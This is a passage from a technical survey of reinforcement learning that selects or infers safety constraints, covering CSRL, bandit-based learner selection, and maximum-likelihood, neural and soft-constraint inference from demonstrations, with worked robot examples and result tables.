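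- The return of every optimal learner converges to $\mu^*$.

The theorem applies when the bonus has the form $z(h)/n^{\eta}$ with $0 < \eta < 1/2$, where $z(h)$ never decreases and $z(h)^{1/\eta}$ grows more slowly than $h$. Under these conditions, as the number of episodes goes to infinity, CSRL will have chosen at least one optimal learner more often than each suboptimal learner.

The proof has three steps. First, a learner that CSRL never removes runs for infinitely many episodes, because its bonus grows without limit while it is not chosen. Second, at least one optimal learner is never removed, because CSRL always keeps a looser one. Third, if a suboptimal learner had run at least as often as that optimal learner, its bonus would be no larger and its average return would be lower in the long run, so CSRL would choose the optimal learner instead.

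Theorem 1 gives a weak guarantee. With 13 learners, only one of them optimal, it would hold even if the optimal learner controlled barely more than a thirteenth of the episodes. It also gives no number of episodes after which the optimal learner must be ahead. A second theorem bounds how fast the average return approaches $\mu^*$, but it assumes that the learners have known rates of convergence and don't share data.

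Theorem 1 also gives no reason to prefer the tightest optimal learner, although the method is meant to find it. Under the theorem, C0 and the yard rule are equally good for the robot.

The result also depends heavily on its assumptions. "Optimal" means the best policy that any learner settles on, which could be far from the best policy possible. Assuming that every optimal learner converges to $\mu^*$ means assuming that the base algorithm succeeds whenever its rule permits success, which isn't generally guaranteed for neural-network learners.

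Mu and colleagues write that the bonus in their experiments qualifies for the theorem, but it has $\eta = 1/2$, which the theorem excludes. The proof never uses the upper limit on $\eta$, so this is probably a slip in the statement and not a gap in the result. The proof does rely on $z(h)$ growing without limit. The stated conditions don't require this, but the logarithm used in the experiments satisfies it.

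### SSBAS, a predecessor without elimination

Treating learners as arms of a bandit is an older idea than CSRL. Laroche and Féraud (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Selection*, developed it for choosing among learners with different settings, such as the size of a neural network. Their learners are off-policy, and all of them train on every episode, whichever learner was in control.

ESBAS deals with the problem that learners change while the bandit is comparing them. It divides training into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 episodes and so on. All the learners update their policies at the start of a period and then keep them fixed until it ends. A new UCB1 bandit starts in each period and chooses among the fixed policies. Each learner therefore has a constant expected return within a period, as bandit theory requires, and old returns can't lower the average of a learner that has improved.

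Laroche and Féraud measure how much return ESBAS loses by not always choosing the learner that is best at the time. If the learners end up with different returns, and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best learner and a worse one, the loss after $T$ episodes grows no faster than $\log^2(T)/\Delta$. Telling two learners apart takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ episodes, so a gap of 0.2 between C0 and C1 would take a few dozen episodes to detect, and a gap of 0.02 would take thousands. If the gap is too small to detect within the available episodes, choosing the wrong learner reduces the return only slightly.

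"Reinforcement Learning AlgorithmSelection" points out that this measure is short-sighted. ESBAS is designed to find the learner that is best now, not to train the one that will be best later.

SSBAS adapts ESBAS to learners that update after every step. Laroche and Féraud tested it on a fruit-collecting task and on the Atari game Q*bert, where running networks of several sizes in parallel improved final performance by a wide margin. Mu and colleagues used SSBAS as their main comparison and gave it the same restricted learners and bonus as CSRL, so differences between the two methods come mainly from elimination.

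### The film, tutoring and Lunar Lander experiments

Mu and colleagues compared CSRL with SSBAS, with a single unrestricted learner, and with a learner that used the best restriction from the start. The last is unrealistic, because nobody knows the best restriction in advance, but comparing against it indicates how much training time goes into finding that restriction. They used four simulators. The candidates in one, which simulates HIV treatment, raise the separate problem of a set with no good restriction.

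The film simulator is based on 100,000 ratings by 1,000 users. At each step the program recommends one of five genres, and the state records its last four recommendations. The reward is a predicted rating. The simulated user may leave after any film, with a probability that falls from 1.4% to about 1.0% as the recommendations become more varied. Some of the 12 candidate rules require a minimum number of different genres, while others require an exact number or also ban the least popular genres. The base learner is UCRL, an algorithm for small problems that explores by using optimistic estimates for what it hasn't tried. Mu and colleagues averaged the results over 200 runs with different random seeds.

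In the tutoring simulator, the pupil is a neural network trained to predict answers from data on 3,274 algebra students. The program chooses among 51 problems over 100 time steps, and earns 1 point for each problem when the predicted chance of a correct answer first passes 85%. Each of the 13 candidate charts allows only unmastered problems whose prerequisites the pupil has mastered. The simulator assumes that the pupil always reaches a correct answer eventually, using textbooks or other resources, which makes the program's task easier than it would be in a real class. These results come from 20 runs.

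In Lunar Lander, a standard test, the program fires engines to land a craft safely. It has four actions, and crashing or firing the engines lowers its return. Mu and colleagues first made six "pilots", policies of varying skill. Six of the ten candidates require the program to copy one pilot, three let it choose between the actions of two pilots, and the last imposes no restriction. These results come from 40 runs.

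The table shows how many episodes each method needed to reach 90% and 97% of the highest average return observed in each simulator.

| Simulator and level | CSRL | SSBAS | No restrictions | Best restriction known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, 90% | 1,408 | 1,402 | 2,160 | 0 |
| Film, 97% | 14,400 | 25,100 | over 30,000 | 0 |
| Tutoring, 90% | 790 | 2,410 | 16,000 | 360 |
| Tutoring, 97% | 1,144 | 5,200 | over 30,000 | 932 |
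| Lunar Lander, 90% | 580 | 3,011 | 1,600 | 201 |
| Lunar Lander, 97% | 1,330 | 3.4 times CSRL | 2,145 | 1,273 |

For the last entry in the SSBAS column, Mu and colleagues give a margin of 0.7 either way.

In the film experiment, the learner reached 97% of the top return without any training when given the best restriction, so the other methods spent their episodes finding out which restriction to use. Elimination reduced the number of episodes needed to reach 97% of the top return, but not 90%, where the difference between 1,408 and 1,402 episodes was within the margins of error.

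Mu and colleagues expect elimination to matter little when the best candidate is far ahead of the others, because the upper confidence bound then finds it quickly. The film experiment may have a more specific explanation, because there CSRL removed a learner only if its average was two standard deviations below the best. The general description of the method doesn't include this margin, which protects good learners but delays the removal of bad ones.

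CSRL's advantage was clearest in tutoring, where it reached 90% in a third of the episodes SSBAS needed and a twentieth of those the unrestricted learner needed. It reached 97% only about 200 episodes later than the learner that was given the best chart from the start.

However, the restrictions may not account for the whole gap between 790 and 16,000 episodes. The learners sometimes explore by taking a random action, and the probability of this shrinks after every training update. Mu and colleagues multiplied it by 0.999 for the restricted learners, which halves it after about 700 updates, but by 0.99999 for the unrestricted learner, which takes about 69,000 updates to halve it. The unrestricted learner may well need more exploration because it must choose among 51 problems, but acting at random for far longer would by itself lower its return. The comparison with SSBAS is more reliable because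 both methods select among the same learners.

In Lunar Lander, SSBAS needed almost twice as many episodes as the unrestricted learner to reach 90%. Giving the agent a list of restrictions therefore slowed learning unless the agent could also discard the bad ones. With elimination, the agent needed only about a third as many episodes as the unrestricted learner. At 97%, CSRL matched the best restriction within the margins of error.

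Mu and colleagues suggest that restrictions help more when there are more actions to explore. The results fit this. The unrestricted learner took 20 times as long as CSRL in tutoring, which has 51 actions, but less than 3 times as long in Lunar Lander, which has 4. The tutoring figure is uncertain, though, because of the difference in exploration settings.

### Sensitivity to the settings

The multiplier $c$ is hard to choose before training because it has to suit the scale of the returns, and the designer may not know the highest return possible. When Mu and colleagues tried several values in Lunar Lander, both CSRL and SSBAS did better at first with $c = 0.05$ but then improved much more slowly. The earlier robot example, with 60, 10 and 30 episodes, shows why. At $c = 0.05$, all three bonuses would be below 0.04, so the agent would follow whichever learner had the best average so far.

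With $c = 3$, SSBAS did significantly worse, while CSRL's performance held up. In the robot example, C2 would score 2.54, well above C1 and C3, so a large bonus makes the agent keep choosing C2, its worst learner. CSRL can stop this by removing C2. Mu and colleagues therefore advise a designer who is unsure of the highest possible return to guess high. A high guess makes the bonus large relative to the scaled returns, and CSRL tolerates a bonus that is too large better than one that is too small.

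The tutoring experiments also varied $T_l$, the threshold below which a learner's estimates count as settled. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 made CSRL faster, even though it must have removed some learners too early. Lowering it to 0.00125 delayed removals so much that CSRL performed almost like SSBAS.

Too high a threshold might do more harm in domains other than tutoring. Most of the tutoring charts have several slightly looser charts in the candidate set, so if CSRL removes a good one by mistake, a similar one is likely to remain. In Lunar Lander, the only candidates looser than a single pilot are one pair of pilots and no restriction.

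### Earlier uses of rules from people

CSRL applies the same rule for a whole episode and eventually keeps or discards it. Two earlier methods made use of rules that help only some of the time.

In *Coordination Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Lau, Lee and Hsu, 2012), a program decides in every state which expert rules to apply. One part of the program switches rules on or off, another chooses among the actions that remain, and both learn from the same reward. In the paper's football game, one rule forbids passing to a teammate who is about to move next to an opponent. The rule is usually sensible, but if the teammate is right in front of the goal, the pass may be worth the risk.

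With $K$ rules, there are $2^K$ combinations to choose from in each state. The program reduces this number by switching off any rule it couldn't break at that moment, such as a passing rule when a player doesn't have the ball.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on games against scripted opponents. In a battle of 10 marines against 13 unpredictable enemies, the program won 76.1% of games, while a version with rules for individual marines but none for coordination won 29.1%. In football against an aggressive team, the two versions won 81.5% and 79.5% respectively, so the benefit of coordination rules depended heavily on the game. Lau and colleagues warn that rules that always apply may restrict the program too much.

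In CSRL, the allowed actions can depend on the state, so a designer can get a similar effect by writing the exception into the rule. But the designer has to know the exception in advance, whereas Lau and colleagues' program learns it.

Rosalia, Tokadlı and colleagues (2015), in *Discovery, Evaluation, and Exploration of Human Supplied Options and Constraints*, collected rules from people who played Pac-Man. Skilled players said to avoid ghosts and to stay in a quarter of the board until all the food there is gone. The players didn't always follow these rules, and an agent that always obeyed the second one did badly.

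An agent that avoided ghosts but could sometimes break the bad rule scored 5 to 277 points higher than an agent that dropped the bad rule and only avoided ghosts. The first agent could break the rule 20% of the time at the start of training, and this rose steadily to 100% by the end, so the rule guided early exploration and had no force later. CSRL can't relax a rule this way, because each of its learners must always obey its own rule.

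To find out which rules to obey, Rosalia and colleagues train separate groups of agents with each rule alone and with both together. They compare the groups' average scores with a statistical test, and add training episodes until the differences are clear. This gives a cleaner comparison than CSRL does, because every group gets the same amount of training. But it uses many more episodes, since each group needs enough agents for the test and the bad rules get as many episodes as the good ones.

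### Selection methods from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments cast doubt on the use of upper confidence bounds to choose between learners. Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, compared six selection methods in three simulated physical environments. The five learners all used PPO, an algorithm for training neural-network policies, and differed only in how much each update changed the network. The upper confidence bound gave the highest return early in training but then levelled off, because it kept choosing a learner that was best at the start and rarely tried the ones that were better later. The experiment used only three random seeds.

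Constraints could easily produce the same pattern, since a tight constraint often leads early and a looser one overtakes it. CSRL is partly protected because shared data lets neglected learners improve, and because it can eliminate an early leader once that learner's estimates settle. But it can do so only after another learner has a higher average, which may take very long if CSRL seldom runs that other learner. Afshar and Pacchiano's learners differed in their settings, not their constraints, and did not share data, so it remains unclear how much this problem affects CSRL.

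Their preferred method, D³RB, was published by Dann and colleagues in 2024. It assumes that a good learner's regret after $n$ episodes is at most $d\sqrt{n}$ for some number $d$. The method starts with the same low guess $\hat d_i$ for every learner and runs the learner with the smallest value of

$$\hat d_i\sqrt{n_i}.$$

After each episode, the method checks whether the learner's guess is still plausible. It adds the regret per episode that the guess allows, plus a margin for chance, to the learner's average return. If the total is below what another learner has reliably earned, the guess was too low and the method doubles it. A learner with a larger guess then waits longer for its next turn. If C2's guess is four times C1's, C2 gets about a sixteenth as many episodes.

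D³RB comes with a stronger guarantee than Theorem 1. With high probability, its total regret after $T$ episodes is at most of the order of

$$d_* M\sqrt{T} + d_*^2\sqrt{MT},$$

where $M$ is the number of learners and $d_*$ is the regret coefficient of the best one. This limits the return lost in a finite number of episodes, although the limit gets looser as the designer adds learners.

Because the method is cautious, it keeps running bad learners. Afshar and Pacchiano also used it to choose among three network designs on four Atari games. The method matched the best design, which received between 41% and 58% of the episodes. The weakest design failed in almost every game and still received between 19% and 28%. CSRL can avoid this by removing a learner completely, but doing so relies on its sign that the learner has stopped improving.

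*Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) studies how to choose among learners in bandit problems, which are simpler than full reinforcement learning because actions don't affect later states. The method starts with a prior over the reward of each action and updates it with data from all the learners. In each round, it draws a plausible set of average rewards from the posterior, uses them to estimate how much each learner has lost so far, and runs the learner with the smallest estimated loss.

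For example, the robot might draw values of 9 for the carpet, 8 for the tiles and 5 for the yard. If C1's learner has taken the tiles ten times and the yard twice, its estimated loss is $10 \times 1 + 2 \times 4 = 18$. If C0's learner has taken the carpet six times and the yard twice, its estimated loss is 8, so the robot runs C0. A learner with few episodes has had little time to accumulate loss, so it also gets a turn. The estimates depend on the actions each learner took, so when C2's learner crosses the yard, the loss estimate improves for every learner that has used the yard.

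Afshar and colleagues report that performance consistently improved when the learners also shared data. This supports the sharing in CSRL, though their setting is simpler. Their regret guarantee assumes a correct prior. In experiments with a wrong prior, the method could still recover if at least one available learner had a correct prior.

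## Choosing among candidates by how well they explain demonstrations

A robot can't learn a safety requirement from return, but it can sometimes learn one from the behaviour of someone who respects it. For example, the robot's owner takes the tiles although the carpet would earn more reward. In 2018, Chou, Berenson and Ozay built a method on this idea. It samples routes that would have earned more than the demonstrated one and infers that each must include something forbidden. Scobee and Sastry point out that this leaves many possible constraints and no principled way to rank them. Their method ranks the candidates by how probable each one makes the demonstrations. It assumes that the reward is known and only the constraint is unknown.

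### The likelihood of a demonstration

A trajectory $\xi$ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and $R(\xi)$ is its return. The method assumes that the demonstrator usually picks trajectories with high returns but sometimes picks worse ones. Under a candidate constraint $C$, the probability of an allowed trajectory is

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed by } C} e^{\beta R(\xi')},$$

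and the probability of a forbidden one is zero. The number $\beta \ge 0$ measures how closely the demonstrator pursues return. At $\beta = 0$ every allowed trajectory is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the demonstrator almost always takes the best one. Scobee and Sastry absorb $\beta$ into the reward, which amounts to setting $\beta = 1$.

If the $N$ demonstrations $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N$ are independent, their joint likelihood is

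$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\xi_i)}$$

when $C$ allows them all, and zero otherwise. The product of exponentials is the same for every candidate, so the best candidate is the one with the smallest $Z(C)$ that allows every demonstration. Let $m(C)$ be the probability that a demonstrator with no constraints would take a trajectory that $C$ forbids. Since $Z(C)$ is proportional to $1 - m(C)$, the method chooses

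$$C^* = \arg\max_C\ m(C) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C \text{ allows every demonstration}.$$

The best candidate therefore forbids as much as possible of what an unconstrained demonstrator would have done, while allowing everything the real demonstrator did.

With no constraints, the robot's owner would take the carpet with probability 0.8756, the tiles with 0.1185 and the yard with 0.0059. Suppose the owner demonstrates one route, over the tiles, and the four candidates have equal priors.

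| Candidate | Probability ruled out, $m(C)$ | Likelihood of the demonstration | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 (forbids nothing) | 0 | 0.1185 | 5.7% |
| C1 (forbids carpet) | 0.8756 | 0.9526 | 46.0% |
| C2 (forbids carpet and tiles) | 0.9941 | 0 | 0% |
| C3 (forbids carpet and yard) | 0.8815 | 1 | 48.3% |

One trip is enough to make C0 unlikely and to eliminate C2. But C3 comes out ahead of the correct constraint, C1.

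### Why likelihood favours the tighter rule

C3 ranks highest because it also forbids going through the yard, which the owner merely didn't do. C1 allows that route, so it assigns some probability to a trip that didn't happen. Under C3, the tiles are the only route, so the demonstration was certain.

The same thing happens with any nested pair. A tighter rule allows fewer trajectories, so its $Z(C)$ is never larger, and its likelihood is never lower as long as it allows every demonstration. Selection by return, in contrast, never prefers the tighter rule. Scobee and Sastry note that if the candidates include every possible set of forbidden state-action pairs, the selected set always forbids every pair that the demonstrations don't contain.

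More demonstrations can correct the error only if one of them uses the yard. Under C1, the owner uses the yard with probability 0.0474 per trip, so the chance of at least one yard trip in $n$ demonstrations is $1 - 0.9526^n$, which reaches 95% at 62 demonstrations. A single yard trip reduces C3's posterior to zero, but until one occurs the posterior keeps rising, to 62% after ten trips over the tiles and 95% after 62 trips.

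A prior that favours looser rules only delays the problem. If C1 starts out twice as probable as C3, it falls behind C3 on the 15th trip over the tiles.

The figure of 62 also depends on how erratic the owner is. If $\beta$ were 0.1 instead of 1, the owner under C1 would use the yard 43% of the time, and six demonstrations would be enough for the same 95% chance. But each trip over the tiles would be weaker evidence that the carpet is closed, favouring C1 over C0 by a factor of 1.7, compared with 8 when $\beta = 1$. A perfect demonstrator would never use the yard. If the robot still assumed $\beta = 1$, more demonstrations would only make it more certain of C3.

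One bad demonstration is enough to cause the opposite error. If the owner crosses the carpet by mistake once in a hundred trips, C1, C2 and C3 all have likelihood zero and only C0 is left. Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to respect the constraint perfectly, which they list as a drawback.

### Adding one constraint at a time

To keep the method from forbidding everything unseen, a designer could restrict the candidate set to a library of plausible constraints, or penalise large ones. Scobee and Sastry instead build the constraint from small pieces. Each piece forbids one state, one action or one feature, such as a type of terrain. The procedure starts with no constraints and repeats four steps:

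1. Compute, for each piece, the probability that a demonstrator under the current constraints would run into it at least once.
2. Discard the pieces that would forbid any of the demonstrations.
3. Pick the remaining piece with the highest probability.
4. Add it to the constraint if it improves the fit by more than a threshold. Otherwise stop.

Finding the best combination of pieces is a version of the maximum coverage problem, for which no fast exact method is known. But after $i$ picks, the greedy procedure has ruled out at least a fraction $1 - \left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$ of the probability that the best combination of $i$ pieces would rule out. This fraction is 75% for two picks and never less than 63%.

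The stopping rule measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution of trajectories matches the observed one and grows as the two differ more. Scobee and Sastry do not use the likelihood of the whole data set here because it shrinks with every demonstration added, even if nothing else changes.

When all the demonstrations go over the tiles, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability of the tiles. It starts at 2.13, falls to 0.05 when the carpet is forbidden, and falls to zero when the yard is forbidden as well. With a threshold of 0.1, the value used in the paper's main experiments, the robot accepts the carpet constraint and stops at C1, which is the right answer.

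But the threshold filters out small improvements whether or not they are real. The gain from closing the yard stays at 0.05 even after a thousand trips over the tiles, so the robot would never find C3 if it were the true rule.

### The gridworld and the obstacle on the floor

Scobee and Sastry first tested the procedure on a 9-by-9 grid, where a simulated agent walks from one corner to another and prefers short paths. The true constraints forbade certain cells, a direction of movement and a type of terrain. From 100 demonstrations, the procedure picked constraints of all three kinds, and every pick was correct, but it missed some true constraints. One that it missed forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The agent would rarely make that move on the way to its goal even if it were allowed, so the move's absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a constraint.

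They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging results over ten draws of the data. False positives, meaning picks that weren't true constraints, became more common with lower thresholds and less common with more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints matched the observed behaviour closely but many of them were false, so a good fit to a few demonstrations is poor evidence that a constraint is right.

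The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the middle of the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares. They inferred the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so that any change in the paths would point to a constraint. The procedure marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, but enough to make visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three free squares. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle, but might also have marked more free squares.

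### Random transitions and tolerated risk

The likelihood formula is exact only if the demonstrator knows where each action leads. In a random environment, it would treat a lucky outcome as if the demonstrator had chosen it. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, replace it with a model in which each choice depends only on what has happened so far. At step $t$, the demonstrator picks an allowed action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}$, where

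$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(s')\right], \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_{a \text{ allowed}} e^{Q_t(s,a)}.$$

$V_0$ at the starting state replaces $\log Z(C)$, so the best candidate is the one that lowers this value most without forbidding a demonstrated action. One backward pass through the episode scores every possible addition to the constraint, and computing time grows at the same rate as in the deterministic method.

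In a random environment, an agent may be unable to avoid a bad state with certainty. McPherson and colleagues therefore give each constraint a risk limit $\psi(x)$, the highest acceptable probability that an action leads to state $x$. A limit of 0 forbids any action that could lead to $x$, and a limit of 1 imposes no restriction.

They prove that lowering a limit never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations, provided the limit still allows them. The method therefore sets each limit as low as the demonstrations permit, unless that would leave some state without an allowed action. This extends the preference for tight rules from routes to risk. If the owner takes a shortcut on which the robot has a 10% chance of skidding onto the carpet, the inferred limit is 10%, even if the owner would have accepted 30%.

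The experiment used a grid with moves in eight directions, each with a 10% chance of slipping in another direction, and 100 simulated demonstrations. Every true and candidate constraint had a risk limit of 25%, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can recover an unknown limit. The first four constraints the method added raised the likelihood of the demonstrations sharply, and later ones raised it much less. The fifth was also correct, but the sixth marked a harmless cell at the edge of the area the demonstrations had covered. McPherson and colleagues say that the method had recovered the true constraints by the fifth pick, but when describing the sixth they mention true constraints outside the demonstrated area that the method failed to find.

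### Keeping a distribution over constraints

Choosing the single most likely candidate discards information. In the robot's posterior, C3 is the most probable rule, and it forbids the yard. But C0 and C1, which both allow the yard, have a combined probability of 51.7%, so the yard is more likely to be allowed than forbidden. The carpet has only a 5.7% chance of being allowed. A robot that keeps the whole posterior can stay off the carpet with some confidence and remain uncertain about the yard. Every remaining candidate allows the tiles, so the robot doesn't need to find out whether the yard is allowed unless something blocks the tiles.

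Demonstrations often fail to determine the true constraint, and *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) describes Bayesian methods as a response to this uncertainty. Most of those methods worked only with discrete states and actions. The paper names one exception, *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2021).

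A posterior keeps the preference for tighter rules because it uses the same likelihood, but it also shows how small C3's lead is. When the data can't distinguish the candidates, the prior still matters, and the designer has to choose it.

### Replacing the list with a neural network

A list of forbidden states is impractical for a robot whose state consists of 18 or 113 continuous numbers. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose adjustable weights are $\theta$. Its output lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means action $a$ is allowed in state $s$. The candidate set is then every function the network can represent. The method doesn't need a model of how the environment responds to actions.

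Training alternates between two steps. The agent first learns a policy $\pi_\theta$ that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint, using the automatically adjusted penalty of Tessler and colleagues. The network then compares the policy's trajectories with the demonstrations and changes its weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\xi_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\xi)\right],$$

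where $\zeta_\theta(\xi)$ is the product of the network's outputs over all the steps of a trajectory. The first term makes demonstrated steps look more allowed, and the second makes the agent's own steps look less allowed. When the agent behaves like the demonstrator, the two cancel.

If the robot starts with no constraint, it mostly drives over the carpet. The demonstrations contain no such trips, so the network's output for the carpet falls and the robot switches to the tiles. The terms for the tiles in the update then almost cancel. But the robot still goes through the yard about 5% of the time, because its policy has the same occasional randomness as the demonstrator model. If the demonstrations contain only tile trips, the updates keep moving the learned constraint towards forbidding the yard, just as likelihood favoured C3 over C1.

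To counter this, Anwar and colleagues add a term to the objective that penalises forbidding too much:

$$-\delta \sum_{\xi} \left|1 - \zeta_\theta(\xi)\right|.$$

The sum covers the demonstrations and the agent's own trajectories, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. Like the stopping threshold in the greedy procedure, $\delta$ controls how much the fit must improve to justify another prohibition, and the demonstrations don't determine its value.

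Learning a new policy after every change to the network would be slow, so the method makes several changes using trajectories from an older policy. It reweights those trajectories to correct for the difference between the old and new policies, and stops when that difference grows too large. Both the reweighting and the stopping rule were important in tests on one of the robots.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on a simple track game and two simulated walking robots. In the game, the agent was supposed to drive clockwise around the track but could collect more reward by stepping back and forth on one rewarded tile. The robots could move backwards more easily than forwards, so the hidden rule forbade positions more than 3 units behind the start. The method matched the demonstrator's performance in all three. An adapted imitation-learning method did equally well, while a plain classifier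 trained to tell demonstrations from other trajectories did much worse.

The differences became clearer when they transferred the constraint learned with a four-legged robot to two others, a point-shaped robot with a different task and a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Agents using the constraints from the two comparison methods never broke the rule, but they earned less reward than an agent trained with no constraint, because those constraints prohibited too much. This flaw had gone unnoticed for the adapted imitation method in the original task because the agent there could copy the demonstrator. Only the constraint from the new method allowed the other robots to reach expert performance. However, the transferred rule was simple. It concerned a single position coordinate, and for the point-shaped robot the network received only the two position coordinates as input.

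### The 2022 benchmark

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compares four methods on the same seven tasks. Five tasks involve simulated robots with limits on their position. The other two take place on a motorway rebuilt from recordings of real traffic. One sets a maximum speed of 40 m/s, and the other sets a minimum distance of 20 m to other cars. The demonstrations came from programs trained with the true constraint instead of from human drivers. Nobody knows exactly which rules human drivers follow, so a rule inferred from their driving could not be checked.

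The benchmark also introduced a variational method, which approximates a posterior over constraints. For each state and action, a network outputs a probability distribution, rather than a single value, for the degree to which the action is allowed. A prior keeps these distributions from moving far from it without evidence. The agent must satisfy constraints sampled from the distributions, which makes it more cautious where the demonstrations provide little information.

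The table gives the share of 100 test runs that violated the true constraint, then the average reward collected before any violation. "Maximum entropy" is the method of Anwar and colleagues, and the last two columns are versions of the two methods they compared it with.

| Task | Maximum entropy | Variational | Adapted imitation | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40%; 3,020 | 0%; 3,810 | 0%; 3,480 | 47%; 870 |
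| Ant | 0%; 8,550 | 2%; 13,700 | 0%; 7,210 | 0%; 12,000 |
| Pendulum | 73%; 1.02 | 39%; 6.64 | 100%; 0.85 | 58%; 5.73 |
| Walker | 19%; 127 | 7%; 93.4 | 0%; 28.4 | 0%; 48.7 |
| Swimmer | 88%; 63.7 | 59%; 191 | 42%; 578 | 84%; 141 |
| Motorway, speed | 31%; 0.97 | 24%; −0.90 | 14%; −19.3 | 33%; −0.29 |
| Motorway, distance | 41%; 2.15 | 31%; 4.60 | 19%; −17.0 | 33%; 3.84 |

The variational method broke the rule significantly less often than the maximum-entropy method in five of the seven tasks. No method was best in every task. Violation rates of 24% and 31% would be unacceptable on a real motorway. The adapted imitation method had lower motorway violation rates, but its very low rewards mean that it hardly managed to drive. Violation rates alone can't show whether a method has found the right constraint, because an agent that accomplishes little has few chances to break it.

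Liu and colleagues also mixed violations into the demonstrations by having the demonstrator act at random some of the time. In the half-cheetah tests, 20%, 50% or 80% of trajectories contained a violation. The agent generally committed more violations when the demonstrations contained more. The maximum-entropy method held up best, but it also got much worse at 80%. It is still a considerable improvement on the original list-based method, in which one violation rules out the true constraint. Its network assigns degrees of permission, so a few bad steps weaken a prohibition without removing it.

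Random disturbances to the robots' movements had little effect unless they were large. Moderate disturbances reduced violations for the maximum-entropy and classifier methods, because the constraints became stricter. When the motorway task combined the speed and distance rules, violation rates stayed about the same but rewards fell sharply.

### Limits that hold on average

All these methods look for actions that are forbidden outright, so they fail on soft constraints, such as the earlier one that allows going onto the carpet in up to a quarter of episodes. An owner who follows that constraint will sometimes go onto the carpet in demonstrations, and the list-based method will then treat the carpet as unrestricted.

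Gaurav and colleagues instead learn a cost function $c$ whose average total must stay below a fixed threshold $\kappa$. Their method keeps a growing collection $\Pi$ of policies and alternates between two steps. In the first, it finds the policy with the highest return whose expected cost under the current $c$ is at most $\kappa$, and adds it to $\Pi$. In the second, it changes the cost function so that even the cheapest policy in the collection becomes as expensive as possible, while the demonstrator stays within the limit:

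$$c \leftarrow \arg\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi \in \Pi} J_c(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\text{demonstrator}) \le \kappa,$$

where $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$.

Suppose the owner takes the carpet in a quarter of the demonstrations and the tiles in the rest, and $\kappa = 0.25$. The robot's first policy always takes the carpet, so the method raises the cost of the carpet as far as it can. The owner takes the carpet only a quarter of the time, so its cost can reach 1 before the owner's average cost exceeds 0.25. The robot's next best policy takes the carpet in a quarter of episodes, as the owner does, and the search ends. The cost of the yard never changes, since no policy in the collection goes there. Absence from the demonstrations therefore does not by itself lead the method to close a route.

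Gaurav and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the demonstrator's behaviour if only one policy achieves the demonstrator's return. The practical version, which loses this guarantee, replaces the minimum over policies with a weighted average that is easier to optimise. It also gives less weight to trajectories that already resemble the demonstrations. Otherwise, the same trajectory could appear both in the demonstrations and among the trajectories they are compared with, and the method would push its cost up and down at the same time.

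They compared their method with the adapted imitation method and Anwar and colleagues' method on two small grids and two versions of a pole-balancing task, using five random seeds. The table shows the average squared error between the inferred constraint and the true one.

| Task | Adapted imitation | Anwar and colleagues | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
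| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Pole, must move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Pole, must stay in the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The new method was the most accurate in all four, but its advantage in matching the demonstrator's behaviour was less consistent. On Grid B and the first pole task, its mismatch scores were 1.26 and 1.63, compared with 1.29 and 1.80 for the adapted imitation method, and the differences were well within the variation between seeds. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that the method of Anwar and colleagues may need separate tuning for each constraint, so the comparison may understate how well that method can perform.

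Their method assumes the reward is known and learns only one constraint. They expect that if the demonstrations are poor, the method will find a constraint that makes them look optimal. For example, a demonstrator who avoids a good route out of habit would seem to be obeying a constraint.

### Learning only from what is clearly suspicious

*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) also criticises methods that train a network on all of the agent's steps as examples of forbidden behaviour. Most of those steps may be harmless, and some will coincide with the demonstrator's. The network can therefore learn to forbid states that the demonstrations visited, and Peng and Billard found this in one of their tests of the maximum-entropy method.

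The method borrows from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from examples of one class and unlabelled examples that may belong to either class. Here the demonstrated states are known to be allowed, and the agent's own states are unlabelled. The method keeps only the agent's trajectories that earn at least roughly as much reward as the demonstrations. It labels a state in these trajectories forbidden if it is farther than a distance $d_r$ from the nearest demonstrated states. It then trains a classifier on the demonstrated and forbidden states, including forbidden states from earlier rounds so that the classifier doesn't forget them.

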